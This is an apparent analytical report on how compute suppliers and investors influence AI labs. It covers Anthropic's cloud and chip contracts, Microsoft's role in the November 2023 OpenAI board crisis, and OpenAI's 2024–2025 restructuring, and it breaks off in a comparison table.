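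A lab that has to wait for computers loses business quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic admitted that rapid growth had made its service less reliable, especially at peak hours, and presented its new deal with Amazon as a way to add capacity within three months. Amazon bought shares at a valuation of $350 billion, although other investors had offered to invest at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon's $5 billion buys about 1.4% of the company at the lower valuation, but would buy only about 0.6% at the higher one. Google got the same price. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic explained the discount. The companies may have settled the price in February, when Anthropic's previous round used that valuation, but Anthropic's need for computers is probably part of the reason.

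Computing is also Anthropic's largest cost. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Had those costs been 10% higher, Anthropic's operating loss of $693 million would have more than doubled, so suppliers could hurt a lab by raising prices, without cutting it off.

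Long contracts protect Anthropic from some of this, but they also commit it to large payments. Reuters saw the draft prospectus in September 2026 and counted at least $518 billion of planned spending with six partners. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of that spending or had to pay it whether or not it used the computers, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If it spends too little with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference.

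These minimum payments make it more expensive for a lab to pause for safety, even if its backers never object. Spread evenly over the life of the two contracts, Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon come to about $2.2 billion a month. A lab that stopped training for a month because a model had behaved dangerously would still owe its suppliers the money. It could use some of the idle machines to serve customers, so the pause would waste less than the full sum.

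Cloud partners also bring the labs customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. They bill the customers, keep a fee and pass on the rest. At the end of 2025, cloud partners were collecting 60% of the money Anthropic's customers owed it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic warned that the partners can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could affect how much computing they allot to it and how hard they sell its models.

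### What a supplier stands to lose

Suppliers of this size also depend on the labs. Microsoft reportedly received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the financial year that ended in June 2026. It received $10 billion in the following quarter, a rate of $40 billion a year. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose a customer it has built data centres to serve and the rest of the $250 billion of Azure orders OpenAI promised, and its shares in OpenAI would lose most of their value.

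Amazon has a similar problem with two labs. At the end of March 2026 its customers had signed contracts for about $364 billion of future services, mostly cloud computing. If that total included all of OpenAI's $138 billion commitment, one customer accounted for more than a third of it, and Anthropic's $110 billion commitment came later. Anthropic's rising value has also greatly increased Amazon's profits. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $27.5 billion from all its businesses in the second quarter of 2026, and in the same quarter it raised the value of its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion.

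A collapse in Anthropic's value would reverse those gains, but Amazon would lose much less in cash, since it had put in about $18 billion by the autumn. As long as computers are scarce, Amazon could also rent most of Anthropic's capacity to someone else, though perhaps at a lower price, because it built its Rainier data centre campus around Anthropic's models. Scarcity therefore makes a lab more dependent on its supplier and also easier for the supplier to replace.

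The labs also have some leverage over cloud partners that design chips. Amazon designs a chip called Trainium as an alternative to Nvidia's, and Anthropic was using more than a million of them in April 2026. Amazon says that engineers from the two companies talk almost daily and that Anthropic's experience shapes the design of later chips. Amazon also has obligations to both Anthropic and OpenAI, under its contracts with them, about how well the chips perform.

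A backer and a lab could each do the other great harm, which makes the most drastic threats hard to believe. Microsoft would not plausibly switch off OpenAI's computers over a disagreement about testing. Smaller pressures are more believable, such as demanding a better price for shares, moving the lab back in the queue for new chips, or refusing to loosen a contract. These suit a commercial negotiation, but it is harder to see how a backer would use them to make a lab retrain a model.

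### Adding suppliers

Labs have responded to their dependence by adding suppliers. OpenAI, which once had to run everything on Azure, now also buys computing from Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Its spending commitment to Amazon grew from $38 billion to $138 billion in early 2026, and Amazon will offer services that use OpenAI's models. OpenAI could make these deals only after its contract with Microsoft became less exclusive.

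Anthropic had more freedom from the start. It trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPU chips and Nvidia's chips, and it sells them through the three largest clouds. It still calls Amazon its "primary training and cloud provider", although its minimum commitment to Google is larger and due sooner. It has also committed $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

Anthropic also rents computers from a direct competitor, SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips. After the first three months, the contract can end on 90 days' notice, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that either side can cancel. By October, the possible spending under Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX's AI business had reached $120.5 billion. Elon Musk can therefore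 withdraw a large block of Anthropic's computers within three months, a power that Amazon and Google have mostly given up in their long contracts. Anthropic can leave just as quickly, which is probably why it accepted the terms.

Anthropic is also reducing its reliance on clouds by leasing chips directly. It has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, which makes chips but does not develop competing models. Neither side can cancel the leases except in a default. Anthropic still depends on chip manufacturers, though, and it disclosed that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has at times been unable to meet demand.

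The November 2026 listing gave Anthropic a new source of money, but its suppliers also took part. Eight technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one, including $10 billion each by Google and Nvidia, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*. Google's purchase counts towards its outstanding commitment, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, so only $10 billion of its April promise should remain conditional.

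### Do several suppliers oversee less than one?

A supplier has less influence over a lab that has other suppliers. The CMA relied on this when it concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. A lab with three suppliers can give its next contract to the least demanding one, so a supplier that insists on strict safety tests risks losing the business.

Each supplier also learns less when a lab uses several. When OpenAI ran only on Azure, Microsoft could in principle track all of its computing. Amazon can measure how much of its own capacity Anthropic uses, but it can't track Anthropic's use of Google's chips or Musk's data centres in the same way. A lab could train a model with one supplier and sell it through another, leaving neither with a full record.

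These effects are weaker during a shortage, though. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. If every supplier is already full, a lab that loses one cannot replace it with the others, so each supplier can still do serious damage.

Several suppliers could arguably make better overseers than one. A cloud company that serves many labs loses less by refusing one of them, so its threat to refuse is more credible. In 2023, Microsoft could not have cut off OpenAI without wrecking its own AI products. Amazon could suspend part of its service to one lab while still earning from another, although owning stakes in rival labs creates other incentives.

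On balance, the public probably lost little oversight when the work was spread among suppliers. Microsoft had more power over OpenAI when it was the sole supplier, but the CMA's examples show it using that power for commercial ends. Losing such power matters for safety only if the backer would have used it for safety.

### Microsoft and Inflection

A small lab may have too little bargaining power to stay independent. Inflection AI, a Californian lab that made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. Nine months later Microsoft hired two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 employees, and put Suleyman in charge of a new consumer AI division. The third founder, Reid Hoffman, already sat on Microsoft's board. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for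 a non-exclusive licence to its models. Inflection survived as a much smaller company that sold AI tools to businesses.

In September 2024 the CMA, the UK's competition regulator, decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger it could review, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. Microsoft had taken over almost the whole team, and a team and its know-how can count as a business under British merger law. The CMA then cleared the deal without an in-depth investigation because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had very few UK users and had struggled to gain or keep them, so its loss would not noticeably reduce competition. That November, Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

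When Microsoft hired Inflection's staff, it became the employer of people whose work it had previously only funded. As an investor, it could have questioned Inflection's decisions from outside. After the deal, it made those decisions itself, and no outside backer replaced it. Four months before the deal, Microsoft had made a similar offer to nearly everyone at OpenAI.

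## What did Microsoft and the other investors do in the November 2023 OpenAI crisis?

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to OpenAI's whole staff. By the following Tuesday night the board had agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The episode is a good test of what a backer can do without formal rights, because Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI and the directors had all the legal power they needed.

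Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival lab, sued over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). By then the court had released emails, text messages and depositions (sworn pretrial interviews with witnesses).

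These sources differ in reliability. The messages date from the crisis, and their writers probably did not expect strangers to read them. The testimony came about two years later, from people with money and reputations at stake. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautions that they are a partial record selected to support Musk's case. Press reports from 2023 relied heavily on unnamed people, but they are almost the only source on the venture investors.

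### Friday: the dismissal

The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They held no shares in OpenAI, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced the dismissal.

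According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (October 2025), Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and waited until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman heard of the discussions, he would find a way to end them. The four directors then voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial.

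In public the board said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned that evening.

The directors told Murati on Thursday night but did not consult or warn Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and gained the right to place 20 of its own employees there. Murati phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Nadella testified that a director should have called him first because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

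### Saturday and Sunday: Microsoft's offer

In his first public statement, Nadella promised continued support for "Mira and the team" and told customers that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" under its agreement with OpenAI (Microsoft, 2023).

He then asked the directors what Altman had done. He testified that he never got a clear answer, and that the board's public wording "just didn't sort of suffice" for a company so closely tied to OpenAI (The Indian Express, *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*). Microsoft's executives had to guess at the reason, and early on Sunday Scott emailed colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Scott's explanation made the dismissal sound like a quarrel between colleagues.

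Microsoft had started work on an alternative before it had this much of an explanation. At 7:42 on Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening he forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for responsible artificial intelligence). Smith's team had the papers ready to file when the state registry opened on Monday. Altman replied "kk". NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit* says Microsoft had set up the subsidiary by Saturday morning, but the messages are better evidence and place it slightly later.

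Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's whole staff would cost about $25 billion, as Nadella confirmed in his deposition. That was nearly twice what Microsoft had put into OpenAI. Most of the money would have gone to matching employees' pay and replacing the OpenAI shares they were due to receive.

On Sunday the board appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella announced the same night that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. In the same statement, he said he looked forward to working with Shear. Microsoft was promising to support OpenAI while offering its staff somewhere else to work.

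Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that it would have been worse to see them join a competitor. At the trial he added that he had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting their own company. Both remarks describe an ordinary wish to protect Microsoft's business, and there is little reason to doubt them.

On Monday, Nadella told an interviewer that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft wanted a bigger part in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*). He also told the podcaster Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". When Musk's lawyer presented this as a claim of control, Nadella replied that he had meant the technology, which Microsoft would still have had if OpenAI had collapsed.

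### Monday: the employees' letter

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter to the board on Monday 20 November. They threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. They suggested new directors such as Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had once sat on OpenAI's board. The next day Scott publicly promised that Microsoft would match the employees' pay.

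Sutskever, who had started the effort to remove Altman, signed the letter too. He testified that he had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. When they revolted, he feared OpenAI would not survive, and he voted to bring Altman back in what he called "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

The letter also alleged that the directors had told executives that destroying the company would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Sutskever later confirmed this under oath. He said the executives had warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and Toner had answered that this would be consistent with the mission, in words more direct than those he could recall. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but he did not think these were among them.

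### The venture investors

When the board dismissed Sam Altman, Thrive Capital, a New York venture firm, was leading a planned purchase of employees' shares at a reported valuation of about $86 billion, nearly three times OpenAI's value at the start of the year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. If it had collapsed, Thrive would have lost a deal it had agreed on, earlier investors the new valuation, and employees the chance to turn their shares into cash.

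The investors played a small public role. Khosla Ventures, an early backer, said it wanted Altman back at OpenAI but would support whatever he did next. That gave Altman another possible source of money if he started a new company.

On 18 November Forbes reported, citing an unnamed source, that investors hoped to bring Altman back through a revolt of senior researchers, a lawsuit and the withholding of Microsoft's cloud credits. Two days later Reuters reported that some investors were taking legal advice about suing the board, but no lawsuit followed. The documents that GeekWire describes include no threat by Microsoft to cut off OpenAI's computing, so withholding credits may have been one investor's hope rather than Microsoft's plan.

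Suing the board would have been difficult for the investors. They had put their money into a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled, on terms that put the mission ahead of profit, and OpenAI had advised them to view the money "in the spirit of a donation". A court might have heard a complaint that the directors had been careless, but the investors had accepted in advance that the directors could act against their interests. The threat of a lawsuit could still frighten individual directors, who would have had to defend themselves in court.

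### The approach to Anthropic

While Microsoft was preparing its subsidiary, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Sutskever testified that under the proposal, Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He thought the proposal came on the Saturday after the dismissal, or possibly the Sunday, and did not know which side had approached the other first.

According to him, the directors held a call with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, its president, Daniela Amodei, and at least one other person. He said Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, though he did not know what they were, and the talks ended very soon afterwards. He opposed the merger but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

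Toner disputed this in a social media post after the deposition came out. She wrote that she had not set up the call, and she rejected Sutskever's recollection of the other directors' views, according to Marketing AI Institute. Sutskever testified under oath, but he was recalling a conversation from two years before and was unsure of several details. Both agree that the call took place, and no one claims that the proposal got much further.

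Marketing AI Institute suspects that the labs' complicated agreements with investors got in the way of merging OpenAI with a rival. It offers no evidence, but Microsoft may well have been able to block the merger. GeekWire describes an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that gave the for-profit company's investors a vote on mergers, and Microsoft had supplied 85% of the investors' money. One of its executives later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft's approval rights still covered changes to OpenAI's structure in 2025. If the merger right had also survived, the directors would have needed Microsoft's approval to merge OpenAI with a rival, though not to dismiss their chief executive.

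### Tuesday: choosing the new directors

By Tuesday 21 November, Altman was negotiating his return with the remaining directors and texting Nadella, Scott and Smith about who should join the new board. The court first released the messages with the names blacked out, then showed most of them during Nadella's testimony. GeekWire published details of the messages.

| Person | Microsoft's view in the messages | What happened |
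|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google's cloud business | Scott strongly opposed her; Nadella also objected | Not appointed |
| Bing Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | Not appointed |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Smith called him "too risky"; Nadella asked to call him | Appointed in November 2023 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Appointed in March 2024 |

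The final agreement made Taylor chairman, added Summers to the board and kept D'Angelo on it. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board.

Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion, and that the board could have ignored it. According to GeekWire's trial coverage, he said he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft was influencing the nonprofit's board without any formal role in it. GeekWire took a similar view, calling the exchange "something closer to a shadow veto".

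The messages show that Microsoft had a say, but not that it chose the directors. Altman asked Microsoft's executives whether they could live with his proposed board, so their answer presumably mattered to him. But Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection, the employees had proposed Taylor in their letter a day before the exchange, and D'Angelo had served on the old board. The messages also cover only one side of the negotiation, because the directors were not in the conversation. Greene might have joined if Microsoft had not objected, or the directors might never have wanted her.

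Microsoft's executives mostly suggested people for OpenAI's board who had run or overseen large companies. A lawyer for Musk asked Nadella why none had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem, and that the board needed the "right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing. According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried about the new directors because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced.

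Nadella also acknowledged at the trial that he had helped Altman return, according to a New York Times report summarised in Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft seems to have made no direct demand of the directors, but it had hired Altman after they dismissed him and offered jobs to the staff they would need.

### The observer seat

On 29 November OpenAI confirmed the new board and announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer. Nadella had said publicly that Microsoft did not want a seat of its own.

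An observer would have learned more about OpenAI's finances and plans than Microsoft learned from its contracts. But the seat probably would not have warned Microsoft of Altman's firing, the event that led to the seat. The four directors had kept their discussions from Altman and Brockman, who were full board members, so they would hardly have invited an observer from Altman's largest supporter. A board can also usually ask an observer to leave while it discusses its relationship with the investor.

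Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, less than eight months after getting it. It told OpenAI that the new board had made good progress and that an observer was no longer necessary. Competition regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union had been examining the partnership, and the seat was an obvious thing to ask about. Microsoft did not cite their scrutiny, but the timing makes it a likely reason. OpenAI replaced the arrangement with regular meetings for its main partners and investors, and reportedly dropped a plan to give Apple an observer as well.

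No one has shown that Microsoft's observer changed any decision, on safety or anything else. Board papers are confidential, so any concerns the observer raised would not be public.

### What the two sides said about the dismissal

Toner testified that the directors dismissed Altman over "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than a "single cause," according to Newsday. McCauley described similar concerns and said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them. She had joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure would withstand pressure from investors, but the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

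Both directors gave the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as an example, saying they learned of it from social media. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months. He accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about the launch itself. Toner has also complained about a test of GPT-4 in India that skipped a required safety review.

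Murati supplied the most direct evidence on safety. She testified that Altman had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same incident. He admitted in his deposition that he had heard about it only from Murati, had not asked the lawyer concerned, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

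Altman has denied being dishonest. When Musk's lawyer asked him at the trial whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In his statement on returning, he said everything he had done during the crisis was meant to keep the team and its mission together. But McCauley testified that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

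The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review, for which the firm had reportedly interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI wrote that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. According to the summary, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It added that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or letting him respond.

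Sutskever's testimony supports the criticism of the process. He called it "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. His memo named several people who could confirm its claims, but as far as he knew, no director had spoken to them.

The finding about safety is harder to accept at face value. OpenAI published only its own summary, not the evidence behind it, and Altman helped choose the people who investigated him. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, and Altman had proposed both for the board in his messages to Microsoft, with Taylor to handle the investigation. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, and Altman would naturally have wanted directors he thought fair.

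The finding may be literally true but misleading. The directors apparently did not think any particular product was about to cause harm. But they were responsible for the safety of OpenAI's technology and could not judge it if the chief executive misinformed them. In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that a lab's self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

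### Why the board lost

Shareholders could not outvote or remove the directors, who chose their own successors, and the independent directors had no shares to lose. Altman's supporters could win only by convincing the directors that holding out would do more damage than giving in. Microsoft's offer made that much easier because it changed the consequences of nearly every choice the directors had.

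| The board's option | Without Microsoft's offer | With Microsoft's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the anger to pass | Staff who resigned would lose shares and need new jobs | Staff could resign together and keep their pay |
| Continue under a new chief executive | OpenAI would lose some senior researchers | OpenAI might lose almost everyone |
| Merge with Anthropic | Anthropic would gain a large team, if Microsoft allowed the merger | The team could go to Microsoft instead |
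| Let OpenAI collapse | Its researchers would scatter and its work would slow down | Its researchers would continue at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control |

The last row matters most. Toner's remark about the mission implied that the directors might prefer no OpenAI to an unsafe one, which would have been a serious threat to investors and staff who stood to lose a lot of money. But after Microsoft's offer, closing OpenAI would no longer have stopped the work. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models, code and methods, and it owned the computers, so no other employer could have let the team continue from where it had left off.

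Microsoft did not start the revolt. Brockman and several researchers resigned on Friday, before Nadella had mentioned his idea to anyone at OpenAI. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Altman could also have raised money for a new company. It would have drawn away many of the same people, though it would have had no models and few chips at first.

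The directors also weakened their own position. They prepared no permanent successor, gave Murati less than a day's notice, and explained so little that neither the staff nor Nadella could weigh their reasons against Altman's. That same weekend they lost the support of Murati, who was their first replacement chief executive and their main witness, since her screenshots had filled much of Sutskever's memo. She supported Altman's return because she thought the company was at risk of falling apart, according to the Particle News digest *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

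The employees had strong financial reasons to want Altman back. Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion averages about $32 million across the 770 employees, though senior staff would have had far more and most people less. The share sale, which depended on OpenAI surviving, would have let employees collect part of this money soon. It went ahead early in 2024.

Money does not explain everyone's behaviour. According to TechYes, Sutskever held $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares, but he voted for Altman's dismissal and testified that he had not been worried about losing them. Many employees admired Altman, many were angry at receiving no explanation, and some may have found it awkward not to sign a letter that 600 colleagues had signed.

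Microsoft probably had little to do with the employees wanting Altman back, but its offer to hire them made their threat to leave much more credible. Without the offer, each employee would have had to weigh resigning against losing millions of dollars in shares, and the directors could have expected some to back down. Altman would probably still have returned in some form, but later and on terms that left the old directors with more influence. The CMA was also cautious on this point.

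Microsoft did very well out of the result. It kept its licence and its largest AI customer, gained a board observer, and never had to spend the $25 billion. Meyer (2023) reached the same conclusion the day after the agreement, in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, and it has held up.

### The three tests of oversight

OpenAI's board could penalise Altman but had trouble finding out what he was doing. It learned about ChatGPT from social media and relied on one executive's screenshots in deciding to dismiss him. Its ability to judge his conduct was mixed, because Sutskever was one of the world's leading AI researchers but had not checked his own claims about Altman. Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week.

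The employees came closest to passing all three tests. They worked on the models, could judge them, and could halt the company by leaving. But few of them knew what was in Sutskever's memo, so they penalised the board without knowing its reasons. Their own wealth also depended on the outcome.

The venture investors failed the first two tests. They had no board seat and no published right to technical information, and they apparently learned of the dismissal when everyone else did. They could press for Altman's return, offer him money and talk of suing without knowing whether the directors' complaints were true.

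Microsoft knew a good deal about OpenAI's business. In early 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when ChatGPT would start charging users and how many subscribers it had, and Altman asked which timing Nadella preferred. The directors had heard much less about ChatGPT's launch. But most of Microsoft's information came through Altman or his staff, so it was poorly placed to find out whether Altman was honest.

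Microsoft also had the expertise to judge OpenAI's technology and enough power to help overturn a decision by its board. It used that power against the directors trying to oversee the lab's management. Nadella asked for their reasons, and a fuller answer might have changed his mind, but Microsoft supported Altman without requiring one. One complaint was that Altman had misrepresented a safety review. Microsoft could probably have checked this with its own staff, because it ran a deployment safety board jointly with OpenAI, but the published evidence does not show that it did.

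## Did investors reshape OpenAI's legal structure?

After the November 2023 crisis, OpenAI's investors had the chief executive they wanted, but the nonprofit's directors could still dismiss him and had no duty to act in investors' interests, and investors' returns were capped. Over the next two years, investors made new funding depend on OpenAI becoming a more ordinary company, and they got shares with no limit on returns. The nonprofit kept its power to choose the directors, mainly because the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to a plan that would have ended that power.

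### Why investors disliked the capped-profit company

OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 because Microsoft and other backers wanted a return and would not donate billions of dollars (Fortune, 2025). The arm sold them a share of future profits instead of ordinary shares. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had a legal duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

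The cap of 100 times limited the few enormous gains that venture investors rely on to make up for their losses on many other companies. Later investors got lower caps. Capped claims are also awkward to sell on a stock exchange, where buyers expect shares that can keep rising. And in 2023 the directors had shown that they would remove a chief executive without asking investors. OpenAI said in its December 2024 proposal for a new structure that investors putting in large sums needed conventional shares.

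The caps had probably loosened before then. Musk's lawyers claimed that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 made OpenAI remove them, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Press reports from 2023 described a milder change, with the caps rising 20% a year from 2025 and doubling in about four years. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by groups that opposed the restructuring, says the caps disappeared with the 2025 reorganisation.

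### The money that depended on a new structure

Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024 received convertible notes. The notes would become shares only if OpenAI freed its for-profit company from the nonprofit's control and lifted the caps on investor returns. If it did not do so within two years, investors could ask for their money back or renegotiate the price. OpenAI did not publish the agreements, so press reports are the main evidence for these terms.

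SoftBank, a listed Japanese company, disclosed its own terms. In spring 2025 it agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, supplying $30 billion itself and finding other investors for the rest. Most of the money was due at the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025, SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion. Together, the two sets of conditions put up to $26.6 billion of OpenAI's funding at risk.

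Neither condition gave investors a vote, but both made it harder for the board to refuse. Before OpenAI took the money, the directors could ask whether giving up the caps or the nonprofit's control would be good for the mission. Afterwards, they also had to ask how OpenAI would repay money it had probably already spent on computers if they refused. A director could honestly conclude that a weakened nonprofit in charge of a leading lab would do more good than a strong one in charge of a failing lab. The conditions pushed directors towards that conclusion without requiring them to breach any duty. They also helped any manager who already favoured the change, because the board now had to deal with the deadline.

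The threats were weaker than they looked, though, because OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $300 billion in SoftBank's deal and about $500 billion in October 2025. An investor from 2024 who demanded a refund would have given up a large gain, and SoftBank would have passed up the chance to buy shares for much less than their later value. Investors would have wanted their money back only if OpenAI's value had fallen, which is also when OpenAI would have found it hardest to repay them.

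### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would have lost control of the lab but become very rich, owning some of the shares and spending the proceeds on charity. Not For Private Gain describes the proposed nonprofit as "entirely separate", with no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

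Two state attorneys general with no money in OpenAI had to accept the plan. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets there. Either could have asked a court to stop the plan. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, a week after OpenAI announced the $6.6 billion round, and later hired Moelis & Company as financial adviser, along with outside lawyers.

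Critics with no legal power gave the officials arguments. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to consider their view that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission. That month, Not For Private Gain published an open letter, signed by former employees and academics, urging both attorneys general to intervene. Other critics sent a petition to California's attorney general.

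On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It credited its conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, while the Delaware Department of Justice credited "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. Both had reason to describe events this way, since OpenAI wanted to look responsive and Jennings wanted to look effective. But their accounts agree, and investors had reportedly wanted the nonprofit to give up control. OpenAI did not accept that the plan it had dropped was unlawful. Ten days after the announcement, it answered the petition in a letter to Bonta, saying that it was and would remain "fully compliant with its legal obligations" (OpenAI, 2025).

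Investors stayed even though the nonprofit still chose the directors, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December 2025. This suggests that investors cared more about lifting the caps on their returns than about ending the nonprofit's control, perhaps because the 2023 crisis had shown that a board with full legal control could still be forced to back down.

### Microsoft's consent

Microsoft also had to approve the new structure. It had no deadline and could wait, since its existing licence ran to 2030. The press reported in June 2025 that Microsoft was prepared to keep the old contract if talks failed, and that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive conduct. SoftBank's deadline made delay expensive for OpenAI, and so gave more leverage to everyone whose agreement it needed before the end of the year, including the attorneys general.

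Microsoft and OpenAI signed a non-binding outline in September and a final agreement in October. Microsoft accepted a stake of about 27% and loosened its exclusivity in return for a longer licence and more Azure orders. Fortune reported that it also gave up any rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware. No published term suggests that Microsoft used its approval right to strengthen the nonprofit's safety committee or to demand more testing.

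### Who owns and who controls the new company

OpenAI completed the reorganisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, in the new company, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

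| | Before the reorganisation | OpenAI's plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
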